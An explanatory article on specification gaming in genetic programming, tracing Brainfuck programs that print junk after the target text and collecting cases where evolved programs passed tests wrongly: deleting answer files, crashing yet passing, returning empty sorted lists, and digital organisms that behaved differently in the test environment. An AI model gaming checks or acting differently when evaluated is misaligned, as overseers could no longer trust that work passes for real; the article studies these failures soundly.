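# Junk output and junk code in evolved programs: how fitness functions let them survive, and what length bonuses do about it

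## How programs are evolved against a score

Program evolution methods search for a working program by generating many random ones, scoring what each does, and building new candidates from those that scored well. A person writes the scoring rule, called the fitness function, and the search produces the program. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used these methods, under the names genetic algorithm and genetic programming, to fit formulas to data, design circuits, steer robots and produce small pieces of software.

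The fitness function is normally the only description of the task that the search uses, so any requirement its designer leaves out has no effect on the search. An evolved program can therefore get a full score even if it keeps printing after the text its designer wanted, or contains instructions that do nothing. The usual remedy for either kind of junk is unfortunately called a "length bonus", although one bonus measures the length of the output and the other the length of the program.

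### The loop

The search works on a population, meaning a set of candidate programs, which are usually random at the start. Each candidate has a genome, the encoded form that the search copies and alters. In the simplest case the genome is just the program's text. One round of the search, a generation, goes like this:

1. Run every program in the population and compute its fitness.
2. If some program has reached the target fitness, a score fixed in advance, stop and return that program.
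3. Otherwise draw parents from the population, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Make children from the parents by crossover and mutation, put them in the population, and go back to the first step.

Crossover mixes two parents. Single-point crossover picks a random position and swaps everything after it, so parents ABCDEF and UVWXYZ, cut after the second letter, give ABWXYZ and UVCDEF. Much of genetic programming stores programs as trees, and there crossover swaps branches. Mutation makes small random changes to one genome. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm as a baseline for its own neural method. In that algorithm, mutation could insert a random instruction, replace one, delete one, or rotate the string. Every genome had exactly 100 instructions, so an insertion pushed the last instruction off the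 end and a deletion made room for a random new one.

The classic way to draw parents is fitness-proportional selection, also called roulette selection. If program *i* has fitness *f<sub>i</sub>* and the population holds *N* programs, its chance of being the one drawn is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>* / (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>N</sub>*)

If three programs score 50, 30 and 20 points, their chances of being selected are 50%, 30% and 20%. Poor programs can still be selected, by design, because a bad program may contain a good fragment. Small differences in score hardly affect selection, since a program with 1,010 points is only 1% more likely to be selected than one with 1,000.

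The stopping rule is much stricter than the choice of parents. In *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017), the search halts as soon as any program reaches the target score, and many systems do the same. If the target includes the last ten points, the search cannot end successfully without them, however little they affect which programs become parents. If the target leaves out some property, the search returns the first program to reach the target even if it lacks that property, and there are no later generations in which to improve it.

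Evolving programs against a score works only if the score gives partial credit. If a correct output scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the search has little to guide it, because, as Abolafia and colleagues point out, the near neighbours of a perfect program may all score zero. They therefore compared outputs character by character and gave more points for closer values. This approach can do much better than random guessing. On the task of printing HELLO, with a limit of 20 million executed programs per run, their genetic algorithm succeeded in 12 of 25 runs, and uniform random search in none.

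### A language with eight instructions

Many of these experiments use Brainfuck (BF), a deliberately tiny language that Urban Müller designed in 1993. A BF program works on a row of memory cells, all zero at the start, and uses a pointer to mark the current cell. Each instruction is a single character.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
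| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | Print the value of the current cell as a character |
| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `[` | If the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not 0, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

A cell normally holds a number from 0 to 255 and wraps around at both ends, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0 and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 255. The language does not guarantee wrapping; according to Cristofani's *Yet another brainfuck reference*, a cell at its maximum may or may not return to its minimum. But the conventions in Esolang's *brainfuck*, a page on a wiki for unusual programming languages, call for wrapping, and Abolafia and colleagues also used wrapping cells. With wrapping, the loops `[-]` and `[+]` both empty a cell, the first by counting down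 to zero and the second by counting up until the value wraps.

In the program `++[>+++<-]>.`, the two plus signs set the first cell to 2. Because that is not zero, the program enters the loop, where it moves right, adds 3 to the second cell, moves back and subtracts 1 from the first. The cells now hold 1 and 3. The first cell is still not zero at the closing bracket, so the loop repeats, after which the cells hold 0 and 6. The first cell is now zero, so the loop ends. The pointer then moves right and the program prints 6.

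The character the program prints for a 6 depends on the character code. Ordinary BF uses ASCII, in which capital letters start at 65, but Abolafia and colleagues numbered the letters from A = 1 for their HELLO task. That numbering keeps examples short, and with it the program prints F.

BF is miserable to write by hand, but its simple syntax suits evolution. In most languages, a random string of characters will not run. In BF, the only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, and Abolafia and colleagues found that the search became easier when their interpreter ignored these. Every string of BF's eight characters is then a program that runs, though its behavior is usually worthless. The search space is still enormous, with 8<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, programs of 100 instructions.

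### Trailing output and unused code

Suppose the wanted output is CB, and the fitness function looks at the first two characters and ignores the rest. (Call any such rule, one that checks only some of what a program prints, a partial-output score.)

The program `+++[.-]` sets a cell to 3, then prints and counts down until the cell is empty, which produces CBA. The wanted text is CB, so the program gets full marks, and the A is trailing output, meaning output that comes after the wanted text is complete. The same instruction prints all three letters, and nothing in the program can be cut without losing the C or the B. Without one of the plus signs it would start at B, without the minus sign it would print C forever, and without the brackets it would print a single C.

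The program `+++.><-.` prints CB and stops, which is exactly the required output. The pair `><` in the middle moves the pointer right and then back, so deleting it doesn't change what the program prints. Instructions that can be removed without changing the scored behaviour are unused code. Research papers often call them introns, after the stretches of a gene that a cell cuts out before making a protein.

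A program can have both. The program `+++.-.-.` prints CBA, and under the two-character score its last two instructions are unused code that also produces the trailing A. Whether code is unused depends partly on the score, however. Under a score that compares the entire output with CB, those two instructions are no longer unused, because deleting them would turn a failure into a pass.

Whether an instruction counts as unused also depends on the tests. One that matters only for inputs longer than any in the test set counts as unused, even though a user with a longer input would need it. Unused code may still run, as the `><` pair does every time, or it may never run, like a loop at the start of a BF program, where the cell is still zero. Some instructions can be removed only together. If only the `>` were removed from that pair, the `<` would push the pointer off the left end of the memory,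 with results Cristofani describes as unpredictable.

Some set-ups guarantee unused code. In the main experiments of Abolafia and colleagues, every program had to be 100 instructions long, but most of the tasks needed far fewer, so most of the instructions did nothing. When length can vary, programs can grow over the generations without a matching gain in fitness, which the literature calls bloat.

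### Three quantities called length

"The program is too long" can mean that it prints too many characters, that it contains too many instructions, or that it takes too many steps to run. These come apart even in very small programs:

| Program | Output | Characters printed | Instructions | Steps executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `++[>+++<-]>.` | F | 1 | 12 | 19 |
| `+++.-.` | CB | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| `+++.><-.` | CB | 2 | 8 | 8 |
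| `+++[.-]` | CBA | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| `+[.]` | A, repeated forever | no limit | 4 | no limit |
| `+[]` | nothing | 0 | 3 | no limit |

Counting characters detects trailing output and output that breaks off early. It doesn't check which characters are printed, so a program that prints XY has the right length for CB. It also doesn't detect unused code, so the two programs that print CB get the same count.

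Counting instructions can point to unused code, though only by comparison. Eight instructions are too many for CB because six will do, and for a harder task nobody may know the shortest program. As a check on output the count is useless, and it can even point the wrong way. Under the two-character score `+++[.-]` and `+++.><-.` tie, so a bonus for shorter programs would put the first, which prints a surplus A, ahead of the second, which prints exactly what the designer wanted. (The six-instruction program beats both, but the search has to find it first.)

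Counting steps catches programs that finish slowly or never finish. Every evaluator needs some limit on execution, since a single endless loop would otherwise stall the whole search. Preferring short programs doesn't replace this limit, because even a program as short as `+[]`, with three instructions, can run forever. Becker and Gottschlich saw many endless loops in early generations, so they cap the number of instructions a program may execute.

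Abolafia and colleagues controlled output length, running time and program length. They deducted points for each missing or surplus character of output and gave a negative reward to any program that ran past 5,000 steps. In a separate set of runs, where programs could vary in length, they added a bonus for having fewer instructions.

### Gaming, bugs and overfitting

The usual term for a program printing CBA and receiving full marks for CB is specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that meets the stated objective to the letter without achieving what its designer intended. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a learning system to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block upside down. Specification gaming does not require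 cunning. A program that prints CBA by accident also counts, because mutation and selection operate without any information about what the designer wanted.

An ordinary bug makes a program fall short of what its author wrote it to do. If a bug in an evolved program changes the scored output, the program loses points, and selection works against it. A program that games the score loses no points. The fault is in the task description, so a better search only finds it sooner. Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that gaming is not a flaw in the learning algorithm.

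Specification gaming can also rely on bugs. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, relying on a bug in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues still count this as specification gaming because the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulator's physics were sound, and that assumption was part of the task description. A reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy of their essay, DeepMind's *Specification gaming*, distinguishes faults in a specification's design from faults in its implementation. Evolution can exploit both design faults, such as a score that deliberately stops checking after two characters, and implementation faults, such as an interpreter that misreports what a program printed.

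Overfitting is harder to separate from gaming. A program overfits when it passes the test cases used for scoring by relying on something peculiar to those cases. The standard way to detect this is to run the finished program on held-out tests, which played no part in the search. Abolafia and colleagues did this, and their results varied widely by task. Their genetic algorithm found a program that added two numbers correctly on all the scoring cases in 19 of 25 runs, and 18 of these runs also passed the held-out tests. For the task of removing every 1 from a list, 21 runs passed the scoring cases but none passed the held-out tests. Another task was to output the first value once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. Their neural method produced a program that did this correctly for inputs of up to six values, and no scoring case was longer than six.

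On a broad reading, overfitting is gaming too, since a program that has in effect memorised its tests satisfies the objective as written. But the two problems need different fixes. Testing on more inputs will expose an overfitted program, which got through because the designer tried too few. It would not expose `+++[.-]`, which would pass any number of held-out tests scored by the same two-character rule, because the designer's rule checks too little of the output.

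## Scores that check only part of the output

Kory Becker's AI Programmer evolved its first text-printing programs using a score that checked only part of their output. Becker, a software developer, published them in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Write Self-Modifying/Improving Programs* (Becker, 2013), four years before he and Justin Gottschlich of Intel Labs wrote the research paper. The programs are short enough to trace by hand. All five that evolved under the plain score keep printing after the wanted text, and two of them never stop.

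### The plain character score

In AI Programmer, a genome is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each of BF's eight instructions corresponds to one eighth of that range, so a random number is equally likely to become any of them. The interpreter runs the decoded program and collects its output.

Suppose the target text has *n* characters with codes *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, and the program prints characters with codes *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The score is

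(256 − |*c*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>|) + (256 − |*c*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>|) + … + (256 − |*c<sub>n</sub>* − *t<sub>n</sub>*|)

and a position adds nothing if the program printed too little to reach it. A correct character earns 256 points, so Becker and Gottschlich set the target fitness at 256 times the length of the text, which makes 512 for "hi" and 2,816 for "Hello World". The loop in their code runs over the positions of the target text. It ends at position *n*, however much more the program has printed.

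For "hi", whose letters have the codes 104 and 105, some outputs score as follows:

| Output | First position | Second position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| HI | 224 | 224 | 448 |
| ih | 255 | 255 | 510 |
| hj | 256 | 255 | 511 |
| hi | 256 | 256 | 512 |
| hi, then 151 more characters | 256 | 256 | 512 |

The partial credit is generous. A program that prints the two letters in the wrong order loses only two points, because h and i are next to each other in the character code.

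A program loses all 256 points for each character it leaves out, but extra characters at the end don't change its score. If the target is "hello", worth 1,280 points, a program that prints "hell" gets 1,024. A program that prints the letter h forever gets 1,262, because all five letters lie within seven places of h. The score can therefore favour a program that prints too much over one that stops too soon, well before any program is correct.

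### The program that prints "hi"

AI Programmer needed 5,700 generations, about a minute of computing, to produce this:

`+[+++++-+>++>++-++++++<<]>++.[+.]-.,-#>>]<]`

(The `#` is not a BF instruction and no gene can produce it. Becker probably added it as a breakpoint, because his article suggests running the program to a breakpoint in an online debugger.)

Neither the article nor the paper traces the program, but the rules of BF are enough to do it by hand, with cells that wrap at 256:

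1. The opening `+` sets the first cell to 1.
2. Each pass through the first loop adds 5 to the first cell, 2 to the second and 7 to the third. The loop ends when the first cell reaches zero, which takes 51 passes, because 1 + 51 × 5 = 256 and 256 wraps to 0. The second cell now holds 102.
3. The pointer moves to the second cell, two increments raise it to 104, and the program prints h.
4. The fragment `[+.]` adds 1 and prints, over and over, until the cell is zero. Its first pass prints i. The next passes print j, k, l and every later character up to number 255, and the last one prints character 0.

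The second loop prints 152 characters, bringing the total to 153 with the h. The fitness function checks only two of them, so the program gets a perfect score of 512.

Becker noticed that the program had surplus code at the end and published a trimmed version, `+[+++++-+>++>++-++++++<<]>++.[+.]`. This version still prints all 153 characters, because the second loop produces the trailing output and the cut removed only instructions after that loop. Deleting two more characters, the last pair of brackets, turns `[+.]` into `+.` and makes the program print "hi" and stop. The plain score would have given this exact solution no more than it gave the program the search found.

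The trimmed version also contains unused code. The program never prints the third cell, which ends at 101, so the instructions that fill it could be removed. The adjacent `-+` in the first loop could also be removed, but only as a pair. If only the minus sign were removed, each pass would add 6 to the first cell, which would stay odd and never reach zero, so the program would print nothing.

### Crashing after the answer

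After the second loop, the untrimmed program prints character 255 once more, reads a character of input, moves the pointer and reaches two unmatched closing brackets. These are a syntax error, and many interpreters would refuse to run the program because of them.

In AI Programmer, the error doesn't lower the score. Becker and Gottschlich explain that their interpreter runs a program until it fails, and that the fitness function then scores whatever the program has printed. An error before the i would have lost points, but this one comes more than 150 characters after it.

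Scoring broken programs this way preserves useful beginnings. Most of the random programs in a first generation fail as soon as they run, according to Becker and Gottschlich, and a rule that gave zero to every program with an error would discard the promising ones too. The drawback is that the finished program may also crash. Becker and Gottschlich point out that the "hi" program works in almost any BF interpreter if the user ignores the warnings, but this is true only in the sense that it prints the two letters.

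Endless loops get through by the same route, since whatever a program printed before it hit the limit on executed instructions still counts.

### Five programs that print on

The same hand method works for the other texts in Becker's article that evolved under the plain score. The last column counts the characters printed up to the end of the loop that produces the final wanted letter, assuming no instruction limit interrupts the loop.

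| Wanted text | Generations | Start of the actual output | Characters printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hi | 5,700 | hijklm | 153 |
| reddit | 195,000 | redditgffk | 370 |
| hello | 252,000 | helloorruu | 444 |
| hello world | 580,900 | hello worldgaY | 597 |
| Hi! | 1,219,400 | Hi!!!! | no limit |

One of these traces can be checked against a reader's comment on *Genetic algorithms become programmers themselves* (2013), Hackaday's news item about the project. The comment quotes the output as "Hello worldgaY", which matches the trace except for the capital H.

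In all five programs the last wanted character comes from a loop that keeps running. The program for "hello world" has a loop that prints three characters per pass. The first pass prints w, o and r, the second prints l, d and g, and the third starts with a and Y. In "hello" a loop prints each character twice, so its first pass gives the double l and its second gives two o's, of which the target wants one. That loop does end, but a loop around it starts it again each time, so the program never stops printing. The "Hi!" program prints its i in one pass and an exclamation mark in every pass after that, moving to fresh memory each time. (Becker calls it one of his favourites.)

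The loop that prints the last correct letters also prints the trailing output, so cutting off the tail of the code does not remove that output. To print "hello world" exactly, the loop would have to stop two thirds of the way through its second pass. The plain score does not require this, so a loop that happens to print the next few letters correctly can count as a solution whatever it does afterwards. This may well have made the search easier, since a loop prints several letters with a few instructions. Becker did not run the same texts under an exact-output check, so these results do not show how much easier.

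The limit on instructions did not keep out the two endless programs. Becker and Gottschlich mention that a designer can deduct points from programs that hit the limit, but no such deduction can have applied in the run that returned "hello". Under the plain score, the target fitness is also the highest possible score, so deducting a single point would have kept "hello" from being returned.

### From the rule to the result

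The argument that a partial-output score leads to trailing output has five steps:

1. The score depends only on the first *n* characters that a program prints.
2. Two programs that print the same first *n* characters therefore tie.
3. Every program that prints exactly the target text reaches the target fitness, and so does every program that prints the target text followed by anything else.
4. The search returns the first program that reaches the target fitness.
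5. Programs with trailing output usually turn up before exact ones.

If all five hold, the search will usually return a program with trailing output. Anyone can check the first and fourth by reading the code, and the second and third follow from the first. The fifth is an empirical claim, and without it we can conclude only that the search *may* return such a program.

An exact-output check accepts only one output, while the plain score also accepts 256 outputs with one surplus character, 65,536 with two, and so on. But evolution draws programs, and the number of accepted outputs is little guide to how many programs produce each one. For example, adding `.` to the end of an exact program that halts gives it trailing output, while adding `+` leaves its output exact.

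A better reason to expect step 5 is that genomes are often longer than they need to be. For one longer text, Becker started with 300 instructions, and the finished program needed 209. If the code after the answer is random, with all eight instructions equally likely, ten instructions will contain at least one `.` about 74% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because the `.` prints nothing if the program crashes first or skips over it. It also leaves out Becker's own programs, where the extra output came from the same loop as the answer.

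The direct evidence is that all five programs in the table above produce trailing output. If exact programs were as likely to come first as programs with trailing output, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. This suggests that trailing output is common under this score, but the sample is small and comes from one system, with one published program per text, and Becker chose which texts to publish. It doesn't give a rate that would carry over to another language or another way of mutating programs.

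Running the search longer wouldn't fix the problem. Step 2 holds in every generation, so an exact program that appeared later would have the same chance of becoming a parent as the existing programs with trailing output, and it could spread or vanish by luck.

### Is this gaming, or only tolerance?

If a designer wants a program that prints only "hi" and the search returns one that prints 153 characters, the search has gamed the specification by the definition that Krakovna and colleagues use. They write that it is easy to leave out one of the criteria that make up a desired outcome, and that the specification is then too broad and possibly easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution. Here the missing criterion is that the program should stop after printing "hi".

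The 151 trailing characters neither raise nor lower the program's score of 512, and an exact program would have scored the same. The Lego example is different, because flipping the red block was an easier way to get a reward that the designers had meant for stacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that allows this second reading. It compares a proxy, the reward a system is trained on, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if, for some behaviours *a* and *b*, the proxy is strictly higher for *a* and the true reward is strictly higher for *b*. Two behaviours that differ in true reward but have the same proxy reward don't meet this condition.

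Suppose the designer's true reward is 1 for a program that outputs exactly "hi" and 0 for any other. This reward only distinguishes exact programs from the rest, and no program can score higher than an exact one under the plain score. The true reward and the plain score therefore never rank two programs in opposite orders, so the plain score is unhackable. By this definition, returning the 153-character program is not hacking.

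That result holds only if the designer considers all failures equally bad, and few designers do. A program that prints "hj" and stops gets a plain score of 511, while the one that prints "hi" and 151 more characters gets 512. For anyone who thinks one slightly wrong letter is a smaller fault than 151 surplus ones, the first program is better and the score is hackable. The endless row of h's is plainly worse than "hell", yet it scores 238 points more.

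Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that a reward can overlook details as long as all the overlooked details together matter less than any one of the details it counts. Unlimited trailing output is unlikely to meet that condition unless the designer doesn't care about it.

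The reassuring result for all-or-nothing designers also fails when search methods are compared by average score. If one method returns an exact program half the time and a program that prints nothing otherwise, and another always returns the 153-character program, their average scores are 256 and 512. A researcher who goes by these averages will choose the second method, which never produces the wanted program. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if all randomised behaviours are allowed, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only when one of them gives everything the same value.

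Laidlaw and colleagues proposed another definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. If a proxy correlates with the true reward, hacking occurs when the behaviour that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference behaviour does. Whether the evolved "hi" program counts as hacking therefore depends on the reference. It counts if the reference is a program that a person wrote to print "hi" and stop, but not if the reference is a random program from the first generation, which almost certainly also fails to print exactly "hi".

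How much the junk output matters also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues say that using a loophole is unimportant when the aim is to test whether an algorithm can reach a given objective. Becker called his experiment a proof of concept that a program could write programs for a specific task. For that purpose, finding "hi" among all the things a random program might print is a success, even with 151 extra characters. The extra characters do matter to someone who wants to use the program. Becker and Gottschlich evidently cared about them at some point too, since they added a 10-point output-length bonus for "I love all humans" to keep extraneous text out.

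"Gaming" is thus a fair description of the result but a slightly misleading one of the cause. Among programs that already print the right opening characters, the score neither rewards nor penalises trailing output. Before programs reach that point, however, it favours those that print too much over those that print too little, so "tolerance" understates the bias in the search as a whole.

### Other scores that read only part of the result

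Trailing output is visible in BF because BF programs print. In many other systems, evolved programs print nothing, and the fitness function reads a result from the program's memory, often from only one location.

In linear genetic programming, a program is a list of instructions that operate on a small set of numbered registers, each holding one value. The fitness function typically reads only one register when the program ends. If the task is to add two numbers and the sum is in register 0, the program gets a full score whatever it has left in registers 1 to 7. Stack-based systems such as Push, a language Lee Spector designed for evolving programs, keep values in stacks, and the fitness function usually reads only the top value of one stack. A program that leaves a 7 on top of a 3 and a 12 gets the same score as one that leaves only the 7.

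Steps 1 to 4 of the argument also apply to these scores if "the first *n* characters" is replaced with "the register" or "the top of the stack". The leftovers are usually harmless, because whoever uses the program reads the same place that the fitness function read. They cause trouble when someone reads or relies on more than that. For example, if a programmer puts the evolved adder into a larger program that keeps a running total in register 3, and the adder overwrites register 3, the larger program will malfunction even though the adder passed every test.

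A score that compares position by position can check the whole output. The "Hello World" example in the documentation of the Watchmaker Framework, a Java library for evolutionary programs, gives one point for each character in the right position. The candidates are the strings themselves, rather than programs that produce them. If every string is as long as the target, there are no extra characters for the score to miss.

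AI Programmer sometimes scored the entire output. For a program that adds two numbers, Becker and Gottschlich give a fitness function that converts everything printed to a whole number, then subtracts its distance from the correct sum from 256. If the sum is 7, the output "7" scores 256, "77" scores 186, and "777" scores −514. "7x" scores 0 because it isn't a number. Surplus output therefore usually lowers the score, but the C# function that does the conversion ignores spaces at either end, so a 7 followed by a hundred spaces still gets full marks.

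Becker and Gottschlich's program for choosing between texts, which prints "hi", "z" or "bye" depending on the user's input, had a score with a different weakness. To encourage variety, they gave a bonus for the number of different memory cells a program used, which they tracked through the movements of its pointer. A program can earn that bonus by visiting cells it doesn't need, so this score rewards some kinds of junk, whereas the plain character score gives no points for junk after the answer. The finished program had 650 instructions, not all of which it needed, but they do not report how much of the surplus was due to the bonus.

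## Recorded cases of evolution exploiting gaps in its tests

Researchers have shared stories like that of the "hi" program, with its 151 surplus characters, for decades, mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published by Lehman, Clune and colleagues in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, collects 32 of them. In several, the search evolved a program and an automated test checked what it did. Some of these tests covered too little of the result, as AI Programmer's score did, but others covered all of it and still passed the wrong program.

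### A collection of first-hand accounts

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and picked a "greatest hits" selection that represents the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the stories are generally firsthand. Lehman and colleagues call the collection fact-checked, but they don't explain how they checked it. Many accounts cite an earlier publication, though the citation doesn't always help as much as one would hope.

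"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its stories into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted; unintended debugging, where the search exploits a fault in a simulator or in hardware; legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected; and resemblances to biology. The first two groups are hard to separate. For example, a program that deleted its expected answers is in the first group, although it also relied on a fault in the code that compared the answers.

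### Checks that read too little

Many of the cases come from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for buggy C programs. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. Most of the tests already pass and cover behaviour that the repair should preserve, while at least one fails because of the bug. A candidate's fitness depends on how many tests it passes, and the search stops when a candidate passes them all. Because mutation can delete code, a candidate may pass every test by removing the faulty feature, if no test needs that feature.

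GenProg exploited a gap in its tests on what Westley Weimer, one of its creators, calls its first day. Weimer's 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes a small web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which send data to a server. The five tests of normal behaviour covered actions such as fetching a page. GenProg's repair removed all handling of POST requests. After a sixth test was added, GenProg produced a good repair.

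Some tests did not check the output at all. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined GenProg's published repairs, including those for libtiff, a library for reading and writing image files. For 73 of libtiff's 78 tests, the script checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning no error. A repaired program could therefore pass those tests while writing a ruined image. Of the 155 libtiff repairs that GenProg had accepted, 137 gave a wrong result on at least one of the inputs used to test them.

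GenProg's test code for the programming language PHP ignored whether a program had crashed. On Unix systems, the status of a finished program holds the exit code in its upper eight bits and records a crash in its lower eight. The test code discarded the lower bits and accepted the repair if the rest were zero, so a program that crashed could pass. Weimer summarises the resulting repair as "always segfault", meaning a crash caused by an illegal memory access. Qi and colleagues found another gap. The script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the candidate version of PHP, so a candidate could make the script report success after a failed test. By 2015, the maintainers had fixed the crash error but still ran the tests on the candidate version.

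In another GenProg project, a limit on processor time was supposed to stop endless loops, but the search produced programs that slept forever, and sleeping uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

### An empty list is in order

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired program passed by returning an empty list for every input.

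A list is in order if no number in it is larger than the next one. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to break this rule, so it passes. Rejecting empty outputs would have helped very little, because a list with a single number also passes, and so does 1, 2, 3 even if the input was 9, 4, 7. The tests checked the whole output but did not compare it with the input. A correct check would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

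Weimer reports that more tests gave a better repair. The added tests must have checked something besides order, since the empty list would pass any test that checked only order.

He suggests asking of any test for automated repair whether an empty program, an endless loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it. His examples of bad tests include one that passes any program finishing within ten seconds, and one that passes any program whose output lacks a certain bad string. An empty program passes both, as it generally would any test that only forbids something. AI Programmer's character score, by contrast, gives an empty output zero points.

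### A file of answers that the program could delete

Another set of GenProg experiments compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct answers when it ran. With the files gone, the comparison code gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the others in the population.

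The program that made the deletion gained no lasting advantage, because the others got perfect scores too. With every candidate tied, selection becomes random, and the search has also reached its stopping condition.

In Weimer's slightly different version, the program deleted the file of trusted output and printed nothing, which suggests that the comparison treated a missing file as an empty one. Lehman and colleagues don't mention the empty output, and they cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010) for the deletion. That paper doesn't report the incident, but it does report that two programs were dropped from the experiments because the test set-up didn't isolate badly behaved candidates well enough. The deletion is well attested, since Weimer worked on the project, but the exact mechanism is less certain.

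Schulte and colleagues ran candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one but not an answer file stored inside the simulation. The test has to keep the answers where candidates can't write, and treat a missing answer as a failure of the test rather than a success of the program. Lehman and colleagues say only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led GenProg to working repairs.

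### Numbers too large to store

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software brakes the aircraft by varying the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. Some evolved controllers created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress, so controllers that would have been about the worst possible in reality received perfect scores.

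The rollover resembles a BF cell going from 255 to 0. Lehman and colleagues title the story "Floating-Point Overflow", although in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity. Fixed-size integers typically roll over, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer at some point. Lehman and colleagues do not report a fix, but a simulator could avoid the problem by stopping with an error whenever a value goes out of range. Feldt later proposed using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software.

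A result that looks too good can also be correct. Babak Hodjat tested a distributed system called EC-Star by evolving rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several input signals. The winning solutions seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so the experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation. They ran the solutions on every possible input, and all the answers were right. They then examined the code closely and found that the rules relied on the order in which the system evaluated them, which supplied part of the logic. Testing every input is possible only for tasks with few inputs.

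### A move that crashed the opponent

In a 1997 class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The score was based on winning, and memory was the weak point. One entry was a neural network (a set of connected numerical units) whose connections had evolved.

The network used exponential units to output the coordinates of its move, so a modest internal value could produce a huge coordinate. If the function was *e<sup>x</sup>*, an internal value of 20 would give a coordinate of about 485 million. Evolved players opened with a move extremely far away. Opponents that enlarged their stored boards to include it ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

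Lehman and colleagues don't mention a fix here either. Opponents could have stored only the occupied squares, or the organiser could have limited the size of the board. It's debatable whether the winning player cheated, since distant moves are legal on an infinite board. But it won without showing any skill at getting five in a row, which the tournament was presumably meant to test.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

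Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for room and computing time. The programs that copy themselves fastest become the most common, so there is no fitness function in the usual sense. Ofria's organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain computational tasks.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms become robust to mutation, separately from any improvement in their copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then started to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied faster everywhere else.

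Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during a single test, and so passing. Only about one in a thousand such organisms would pass ten independent tests, but an organism that performs the task a tenth of the time would still pass all ten about 35% of the time. Ofria eventually replaced the test by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the experiment ran and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

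A predictable test also spoiled an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and did the opposite of what their last reward suggested. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

### Which cases resemble a partial-output score

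When a fitness function scores only part of a program's output, scoring the rest closes the gap. That would also work in several of the recorded cases, but in others the score already used everything the program produced.

| Case | What the check missed | Would comparing the full output with a correct answer have helped? | Score compared with an intended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff repairs | The image | Yes | Equal |
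| Sorting repair | Whether the numbers came from the input | Yes | Equal |
| Deleted answers | That the correct answers were gone | No | Equal |
| Aircraft braking | That the stored force was wrong | No | Higher |
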